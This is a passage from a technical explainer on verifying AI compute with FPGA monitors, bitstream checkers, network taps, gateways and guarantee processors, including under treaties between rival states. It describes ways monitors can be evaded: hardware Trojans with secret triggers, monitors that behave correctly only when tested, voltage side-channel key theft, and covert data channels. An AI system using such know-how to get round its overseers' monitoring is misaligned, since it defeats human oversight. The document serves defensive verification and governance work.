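4. The operator supplies the separate packet hashes for those seconds. The auditor checks that they combine to the signed values and that all 1,000 test hashes are among them.

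The test covers the whole route from the server to the record, including shell settings that don't appear in any bitstream. It is good at finding ordinary faults. If a monitor missed 1% of packets at random, 300 test packets would have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. The test is very poor at finding a Trojan triggered by a secret number. A hostile monitor might also work correctly whenever it detects a test, so the test packets should resemble normal traffic.

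The auditor should also have the server send the smallest packets at full speed for a few seconds, to see whether the count of unhashed packets stays at zero. This test could slow a training job, so it should be run during a maintenance period.

Engineers could use planted faults like El-Hadedy's to judge the tests themselves. They could load a dozen deliberately broken monitors onto a spare card, one after another, and run every test on each. If a broken monitor passes them all, the tests need to include another kind of packet.

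### Electrical interference between circuits

Two circuits on one chip can affect each other even if no data connection joins them, because they share a power supply. Gnad, Rapp and colleagues, in *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, describe the voltage lost between the supply and a circuit as

V<sub>drop</sub> = I × R + L × dI/dt.

Here, I is the current, R is the resistance of the supply network, and L is its inductance, which causes a voltage drop when the current changes quickly. In modern chips, L × dI/dt is the larger term, so the voltage dips most when many gates switch at once. A lower voltage slows all nearby gates.

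A hostile circuit can exploit the chip's shared power supply by drawing power in sudden bursts. Neighbouring circuits may then become too slow for the clock and compute wrong results, or the whole chip may crash. A stealthier attack measures how fast signals travel through the attacker's own circuit. That speed varies with the voltage, which depends on what neighbouring circuits are doing, so the measurements can reveal a neighbour's secret key.

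Gnad and colleagues reproduced both attacks on a Lattice iCE40 chip. They crashed it with 1,920 ring oscillators (loops that keep switching on and off), which used about a quarter of the chip's logic. The chip lost its configuration, but they could reload it. In the same design, they recovered the key of an encryption circuit from about 40,000 voltage recordings made elsewhere on the chip.

On card 417, a crash would erase the monitor and cut the server's connection, which somebody would notice. Theft of a signing key would be worse because it would leave no trace. If the monitor signed one record a second in the FPGA's logic, a neighbouring circuit could collect 40,000 recordings in about 11 hours. An attacker might need more or fewer recordings to extract a key from a signature circuit than from the encryption circuit in the experiment.

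The simplest defence is to keep other tenants off the monitor's card. Commercial cloud providers avoid putting several customers on one FPGA at the same time because of such security and privacy concerns, according to *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA*. But the operator's own functions would still share the chip with the monitor, and an auditor might not trust those either.

### The Karlsruhe bitstream checker

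Gnad and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built a checker that works like antivirus software for FPGAs. It searches for features that electrical attacks require rather than exact copies of known attacks.

1. The checker unpacks the bitstream and converts it back into a netlist, including the position of each element. The team extended the open-source IceStorm tools for this.
2. It searches for combinational loops, in which a signal returns to its starting point without passing through a register. Ring oscillators consist of such loops, while ordinary designs rarely contain them.
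3. It examines what the loops connect to. A large number of loops with a shared control signal could cause power surges. Even a single loop with a readable output could serve as a voltage sensor.
4. It runs a timing analysis to find signals that might arrive too late for the clock. Whether such a signal arrives in time depends on the voltage, so it can also serve as a sensor.

A designer can normally tell the timing software to ignore certain paths, which could hide a sensor. The bitstream does not contain these instructions, so they cannot hide a sensor from a checker that works from the bitstream. Legitimate exceptions are also missing, however, so the checker may raise an alarm about harmless circuits that pass signals between two clocks. The example's monitor might include such a circuit where it passes its records to the Arm cores.

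In the attack design, the checker isolated the oscillator loops and their shared control signal. The timing analysis identified the end of the sensor's delay line, both in the original circuit and in the version recovered from the bitstream. Together, the checks took about two minutes.

This evaluation covered two of the three attack patterns, on a design the researchers knew was hostile. It shows that the method can work, but it gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. The tools could not recover the exact routing, which Gnad and colleagues say a completely secure checker would need. They could also miss circuits that use a lot of power but contain no loops. Applying the method to the V80 would take much more work, because the V80 has more than 300 times as many look-up tables as the test chip, and someone with detailed knowledge of AMD's bitstream format would have to adapt the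 tools. The researchers point out that chip manufacturers have this knowledge.

A clean result would mean the bitstream contains none of the listed electrical threats. The checker doesn't test whether a monitor counts packets correctly, and a monitor with the secret 64-bit rule would pass.

### Secrecy against inspection

A checker has to read the design, but designers encrypt their bitstreams to keep others from reading them. *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* (Zeitouni, Vliegen and colleagues, 2021) calls this conflict a paradox of cloud FPGAs. Cloud providers refuse encrypted bitstreams and want to check the netlist before they generate the bitstream, so customers must reveal their designs.

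Zeitouni and colleagues proposed a way to check a customer's bitstream in an environment that neither the customer nor the provider can look into. The system consists of a machine with Intel's SGX enclave technology, which runs the design checks, and a trusted shell in the FPGA. The provider can have the design checked for safety while the customer keeps it secret. In the prototype, the trusted shell used less than 1% of the FPGA on a Xilinx VCU118 evaluation board.

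The arrangement suits automatic checks with a yes-or-no answer, such as a search for ring oscillators. It can't replace a reviewer who reads the source code and asks why a certain rule is there. Both sides also have to trust the enclave, even though whoever hosts the machine has physical access to it. The auditor may doubt the result if the operator is the host, and the designer may worry that the design will leak if the auditor is.

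More recent work has strengthened bitstream secrecy. *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* describes a framework called SAEID, which lets a designer authorise any number of FPGAs from one vendor with a single 384-byte encrypted message. A cluster with FPGAs from three vendors therefore needs three messages. Each authorised FPGA uses its own secret to recover the bitstream's key. The cloud provider stores and forwards the files but never holds the keys.

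SAEID's checks establish that the file is intact, came from a registered designer and has reached the right device. In software tests, they rejected all seven kinds of tampering and substitution that the researchers tried. But they don't establish what the circuit does, so a hostile circuit from a registered designer would pass them. A provider without the key couldn't catch it with a bitstream checker either, because the file is encrypted. An enclave could perhaps combine the two approaches by joining the system as another authorised recipient and inspecting the design there.

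SAEID is also far from ready for use. The full decryption ran as software on a small Arm processor and took 191 milliseconds. The only part built as an FPGA circuit missed its 100 MHz target and would run at about 21 MHz. The framework doesn't yet include hardware-based attestation or checks after loading.

In the running example, the parties can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the monitor's design. They would pay the designer for the work rather than for a secret design. They would then need enclave inspection only for private functions that share the card.

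### The chip beneath the design

All these methods assume that the FPGA faithfully runs the bitstream it receives. A Trojan in the silicon could make that assumption false without changing any file. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that Trojans are a more common risk in the early stages of design and manufacturing, before an operator or auditor handles the chip.

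FPGAs have a modest advantage over chips with fixed functions. The monitor may not exist yet when the factory makes the FPGA, so a saboteur there wouldn't know which look-up tables it will occupy. But the configuration port, the built-in security processor and the Ethernet block are the same in every chip of a given model, and an attacker would most want to alter these parts.

Checking a finished chip is difficult. According to slides for a 2024 talk at 38C3, a hacker conference, there is no convenient way to confirm that hardware is correct just before using it, as a hash can do for software. An electron microscope can show individual transistors, but the inspector has to cut the chip open, which destroys it. Infrared light passes through silicon and can show the inside of some packaged chips without damaging them, but in far less detail.

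Cutting open and destroying a sample of the chips helps only against widespread tampering. If somebody had altered 5% of a delivery of 1,600 chips, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If they had altered just one chip, the chance would be less than 4%. The inspectors would also need a trusted reference to recognise the alteration.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examine the problem from chip design through manufacturing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They conclude that no existing countermeasure gives enough protection on its own. They recommend combining several layers of defence and matching the level of assurance to how critical a chip is, concentrating on the products and workflows where a successful attack would do most harm. Because the industry reveals little about its processes,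 they propose neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. They want the checks to work across borders, even between geopolitical rivals.

The NSA also grades its advice by level of assurance. Its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists a threat catalogue and a level 1 guide for ASICs, both published in August 2026. An FPGA that monitors compliance with an international agreement would presumably need a high level. For a monitor that only helps a company find its own faults, the maker's ordinary quality control is probably enough.

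### When a new audit is due

An audit covers one monitor on one shell, built with one version of the tools for one revision of the chip. A change to any of these requires new checks, but not always a full repeat of the audit.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New monitor | Review of the changed code, proof, rebuild, bitstream check and planted tests |
| New shell | Review of how packets reach the monitor and who can alter the rules; rebuild and planted tests |
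| New tool version | Rebuild, simulation and equivalence check; the hash will probably change even if the code hasn't |
| New chip revision | Review of the maker's changes, security firmware and configuration paths; timing analysis and planted tests |
| New function on the same card | Bitstream check of that function |
| Newly discovered attack | Updated bitstream check of every approved design |

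AMD's *Design Revision Checks* describes how a designer can put a revision number into the FPGA's bitstream. The design can then compare it with the number in a partial bitstream's header to confirm that the two belong together. This would catch mix-ups such as a monitor built for an earlier version of the shell. But anyone who builds a bitstream can enter any number, so an auditor still has to compare the measurements of the shell and monitor with those of the pair that passed the audit.

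Urgent repairs leave little time for a full audit. The parties could agree to run the proof, the rebuild and the planted tests before loading the new monitor, and to finish the code review within a few weeks. If reviewers found a fault, they could tell from the reconfiguration log which cards had run the faulty version and for how long.

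## Monitoring when operator and auditor trust no common device

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how they train and use AI, and each wants to check the other's data centres. The monitor on card 417 runs on an American FPGA, so a Chinese auditor may suspect a back door in the chip. An American auditor would have the same doubt about a Chinese FPGA. Attestation doesn't help, because it relies on keys and circuits that the chip's maker supplied.

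One main proposal for this case is to develop a secure processor that both states inspect and accept. The other is to let each state use its own chips, connected so that either state would notice if the other's chips misbehaved. Neither has been built as a complete working system.

### The case against a jointly trusted chip

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises researchers to put little effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have demonstrated a Trojan made only by changing the doping, the impurities that give silicon its electrical behaviour. It adds no gates and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Even a trustworthy processor would not be enough, because every fast fibre link needs another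 complicated chip to turn light into bits.

Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust. By Cankaya's account, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The draft therefore assumes a covert adversary, a state that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Cheating doesn't pay if

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

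Such a state has to get past every check each time it cheats, so several imperfect checks can be enough to catch it once, which is all the auditor needs. But they don't protect against a state willing to expel the inspectors, and the consequences of getting caught depend on politics rather than on any device.

### How the Secure Gateway Device works

Cankaya and colleagues apply this idea to the links between a data centre and the outside world (north-south). Their proposed Secure Gateway Device gives the auditor hashes of all the data that pass through it, while the operator keeps the data. A model's answer to a user would go through these steps:

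1. The answer leaves the servers and reaches the device just before the gateway that encrypts it for the internet. The site has no other connection to the outside, so all traffic has to pass through this device or another like it.
2. The two sides will already have prepared shared random numbers by a "coin flip". Each side's own generator picks a number and commits to it, which fixes the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them with the XOR operation, which gives 1 wherever the two bits differ. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If either number is random, so is the result.
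3. A component called an active warden cleans the packet's header. It writes the shared random numbers into fields that a sender could otherwise choose freely, and sets the padding to zero. It also keeps a table of the original values, about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.
4. The warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because timing can carry information too.
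5. The auditor's processor hashes the payloads of an agreed group of packets and sends only the hash to the auditor, over a separate fibre. The operator and the auditor each note when it arrives.
6. Passive optical splitters let each side check the other's processor. The operator receives a copy of every hash, recomputes it from the stored data, and would notice any additional bit.

The coin flip is needed because whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them. A fixed rule would prevent this but would make the header values predictable, so outsiders could hijack connections. The two sides prepare the numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for a new coin flip, and they use the numbers in strict order.

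The operator also worries that the auditor's processor could hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light signal. The hashes therefore pass through an operator-controlled stage that converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it with its own timing. The auditor worries that this stage might change or drop hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the stage's output to the auditor's processor for comparison.

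A simple splitter consists of two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light crosses from one to the other. It contains no logic that either side could secretly exploit. Both sides still have to inspect the splitters and the cabling, but Cankaya argues that this is much easier than inspecting a chip. Inspectors can look at the glass under a microscope, or remove a splitter at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

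### What changes for the FPGA

In this design, FPGAs would read the packet headers, clean them and compute the hashes. Stock exchanges already use them for related work. Cankaya cites the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which has installed 60 of Arista's FPGA devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp trading traffic. This shows that FPGAs can keep up with busy links and produce records for regulators. But the exchange runs the building where it monitors traders, while under a treaty the auditor's FPGA would be in a building that belongs to the party it monitors.

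In the running example, both parties have to trust the V80, AMD's tools and the loader. With the gateway, each party has to trust only its own chip. The auditor can choose its own FPGA and build the bitstream itself, and doesn't have to prove to the operator which design is running. A hidden circuit in that FPGA could still read the operator's traffic, but it couldn't send the data out over the monitored fibre without the operator noticing.

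The auditor still has to protect its FPGA from the operator's staff. If they replaced the circuit with one that produced hashes of invented traffic, the operator could later present the invented data and pass every check. Cankaya therefore wants several devices, with chips from different supply chains, to compute the same hashes, so that the operator would have to corrupt all of them at once. The draft also calls for cameras or guards, random inspections, and monitoring devices that nobody can reprogram once they are in operation. Fixing a bug would then presumably require a supervised visit.

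### The numbers for a large cluster

Cankaya and colleagues work through an example of 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Sending every token in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of packaging, gives

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s, or 320 Gb/s.

They cite an FPGA circuit that computes SHA-3 hashes at about 34 Gb/s. SHA-3 is a newer standard hash than the SHA-256 in the running example. Twelve copies of the circuit could hash about 410 Gb/s and would occupy 13% of a mid-range FPGA that costs around $4,000. This estimate excludes the header cleaning.

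A year of this traffic amounts to 1.26 million terabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The €22.5 million covers a single copy and excludes servers and spare drives. However, the estimate assumes very wasteful packaging, and compression could cut the volume considerably.

If the auditor kept a hash for every packet, the hashes would take up another 200,000 terabytes a year. Hashing packets in groups reduces the storage needed but makes each check longer. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and the model sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator needs both answers to respond to a challenge. One hash a month would need almost no storage, but a single check would mean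 repeating a month's work.

Grouping also protects users' privacy. If each hash covered one token in a predictable package, the auditor could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens in advance and read the answers by comparing hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> inputs in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a text, the chip could guess nearly seven tokens in a row in that time. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each package. Hashing 100 packets at a time would also prevent this guessing.

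### Commitment and random challenges

The hashes commit the operator to the data behind them. The auditor later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data and show which computation produced them. If a fraction p of the records is false, one check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − p. The probability that k checks find at least one false record is therefore

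1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this gives 96%. The formula doesn't depend on cluster size, so a site ten times as large needs no more checks to reach the same result.

A small percentage of a large cluster's output is still a lot of computing, though. In the example, 0.1% of the output is 200,000 tokens a second, as much as 100 accelerators produce. Random checks are also unlikely to catch a single theft. The 1.3 terabytes of weights in the earlier example are about a millionth of the year's traffic, so 3,200 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding them.

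About three million checks would raise that chance to 95%. If each hash covers 100 tokens, that many checks would amount to only 1.5 seconds of the cluster's output, although repeating the computations also means processing the prompts. An auditor who worries about stolen weights should therefore plan for far more than 3,200 checks.

The data must not leave the operator's site, but the auditor can't rely on the operator's computers to check the data. Cankaya proposes an isolated room in the data centre with at least three sets of computers, one each for the operator, the auditor and a third party. Splitters send the same data to every set. Each set checks the hashes and repeats the computation, and a result leaves the room only if all the sets agree. Nuclear inspectors have used similar systems, which analyse measurements of a warhead and show only a yes or no.

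Repeating a large model's work requires accelerators, which the auditor may not trust either. The auditor's small trusted computer can give an accelerator the declared inputs but not the declared output, so the accelerator can't pass the check by copying that output.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault. Cankaya warns that a treaty could collapse if the auditor treated every fault as a violation, but that excusing them all could let an operator pass off cheating as a fault. The two sides would need to measure how often equipment fails the checks when nobody is cheating, and to agree in advance on how to investigate failures.

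### What exists, and what the gateway cannot do

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the full device in hardware. They report that a Python simulation processed about 39 Mb/s, but the example cluster would need more than 8,000 times that speed. Other researchers have built an active warden for 100 Gb/s links from a programmable switch, but according to Cankaya, nobody has yet built one in FPGA logic. The two sides would also need an alarm channel for when their processors disagree, and its design is still an open question.

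A small demonstration would need an FPGA gateway, a verification server and one server running a model. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The demonstration could show whether the parts work together, but specialists would still have to attack the system before anyone based a treaty on it.

The largest assumption is that the gateway is the only way for data to leave the site. A hidden cable or radio transmitter would bypass it. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring of the site to other work. The operator owns the building, so the auditor would need permanent sensors and inspections.

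Another limit is that replay may not reproduce the original output exactly. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. An accelerator may change the order depending on how many requests it processes together, and a tiny difference can sometimes change which word the model produces. The auditor must then either tolerate some mismatches or require the operator to record enough detail to repeat the calculation exactly. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software that makes results repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

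Even with the gateway in place, some hidden information could still leave the site, in the worst case at tens of megabits per second.

Like any monitor on the outside links, the gateway also cannot directly observe the computation inside the data centre, so it would miss a forbidden model that never leaves. Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps inside the cluster to help detect the computation itself.

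### Taps inside the cluster, and their cost

A tap copies the traffic on a link. On links between machines (east-west), the copied data include gradients and other intermediate results, which the auditor can compare with the declared job. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the cost of taps for each part of the network.

The outside links are the cheapest to cover. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya allows for 100 times the expected traffic from users' requests, because nobody has published what else crosses these links. Even so, 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each come to $885,000. That is about 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates at $9.3 billion.

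Tapping the storage network would add about 0.3–0.5% to the cost of the data centre. An appendix to the same note gives 0.6–0.75%, but the parts it lists add up to the lower range. The tap could give the auditor a hash of everything the servers read or write, including data sets and checkpoints.

Monitoring the network between accelerators would cost an estimated 0.2–1.5% of the hardware's price, depending on which links the auditor wants to cover. Recording all the traffic is infeasible because a unit of 256 GPUs can exchange up to 204.8 terabits a second with other units, counting both directions. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every optical link and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to an FPGA. At a sampling rate of 0.01%, the FPGA has to process about 20 Gb/s. The parts would cost around $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million price.

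At this rate, the FPGA records the equivalent of about nine seconds of traffic a day. That could be enough to expose a long secret training run, because the run sends gradients at every step and the operator can't predict which link the FPGA will record. A short job could easily go undetected.

Splitters also weaken the signal. One that diverts 10% of the light causes a loss of

−10 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.9) ≈ 0.46 decibels,

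plus small losses at the joints. Cankaya expects even half a decibel to cause measurably more link failures in a large fleet. Diverting 5% is gentler on the link but gives the monitor a fainter signal. Engineers still have to test how well this works on the fastest links.

Copper cables are a more serious obstacle because optical splitters don't work on them. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks use copper between their accelerators. A tap there would need help from the maker of the switches or signal repeaters, so the auditor would again depend on a manufacturer. Google's pods can hold more than 9,000 accelerators, enough for an entire frontier training run, and taps between pods would record no traffic from a run that stayed inside one pod.

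These figures are rough estimates for the taps alone and exclude the cost of guards, inspections and the isolated evaluation room. Cankaya recommends starting with the outside links and adding the storage network next, which seems sensible because cost and difficulty rise quickly further inside.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the main alternative, which is to place an auditable "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator and surround both with a secure enclosure. In the strongest version, all data and instructions for the accelerator pass through a part that this processor controls.

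The processor could check an agreed rule on the spot and issue a signed certificate that the operator had followed it. The auditor would learn nothing else about the work, and nobody would have to repeat the work in a separate room. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by sharing encryption keys only with approved accelerators so that a training run could not spread to more chips than the agreement allows. The rules could change only if enough of the parties named in advance approved.

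Both states would have to trust this processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for a supply chain that is secured and monitored to the satisfaction of all relevant parties. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to build confidence in the processor:

- The designers publish the circuit, and inspectors compare it with scans of randomly selected chips.
- An FPGA runs some or all of the checks. Outsiders can audit its configuration, and its regular structure may make physical alterations easier to find. Loading different but equivalent versions of the circuit would make many Trojans impractical.
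- Three manufacturers each supply a processor, and the majority decides. This has its own risk, because one compromised processor might be able to sabotage the accelerator.

Baker and colleagues add that verification inside the AI chip requires the chip to have secure boot, which lets only approved system software run, and that nobody should be able to disable this protection unnoticed.

The enclosure is a weak point. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. To check past work, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering. To guarantee future behaviour, it must permanently disable the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the rules. It must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip.

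Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the processor into accelerators would take one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips are no longer useful for frontier work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Adding the processor to existing machines, for instance in a replacement network card, would be faster, but the processor would be easier to bypass.

| | Gateway on outside links | Taps inside the cluster | Guarantee processor |
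|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can check | Data entering and leaving the site | Storage traffic and samples of traffic between accelerators | Work on each accelerator |
| Chips the auditor has to trust | Its own | Its own on optical links; the vendor's on copper | A jointly accepted processor |
| Can it enforce rules? | No, it provides evidence | No, it provides evidence | Yes, if the enclosure holds |
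| Cost relative to the data centre | About 0.01% | 0.3–0.5% for storage; 0.2–1.5% between accelerators | 1–2% as a rough target |
| Main gap | Work whose results stay inside | Copper links and short jobs | Proof that the chip has no back door |
| Stage | Software simulation | Proposal based on commercial parts | Proposal, with an early prototype that measures power use |

Supporters of the guarantee processor can fairly object that the gateway only moves the trust problem from the chip to the building. The auditor has to be sure that a site the size of several warehouses has no hidden connection, and that nobody has tampered with the auditor's own equipment there. The gateway also produces evidence only after the event, which is too late if the forbidden work has already done harm.

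Cankaya argues for separate chips because the operator can check the auditor's taps by observing everything they send out, whereas a chip supply chain that rival states both trust would be a "monumental logistical challenge". A hidden flaw in a shared processor could also undermine every site at once. With separate chips, an attacker would have to defeat each side's equipment and the physical monitoring without leaving a trace. Physical security is still unsolved, however, and Cankaya's working draft lists secure installation of the taps as an open question.

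The two approaches overlap. Cankaya expects a combination of trusted chips and mutual observation to be useful, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers redundant or adversarial designs as well as a jointly developed one. The approaches differ mainly on whether inspection and voting can make a processor trustworthy enough to control an accelerator. Nobody has shown that this works for two rival states, so the gateway looks like the better first step for them, but the gateway can't replace the guarantee processor if the agreement has to stop forbidden training before it happens.
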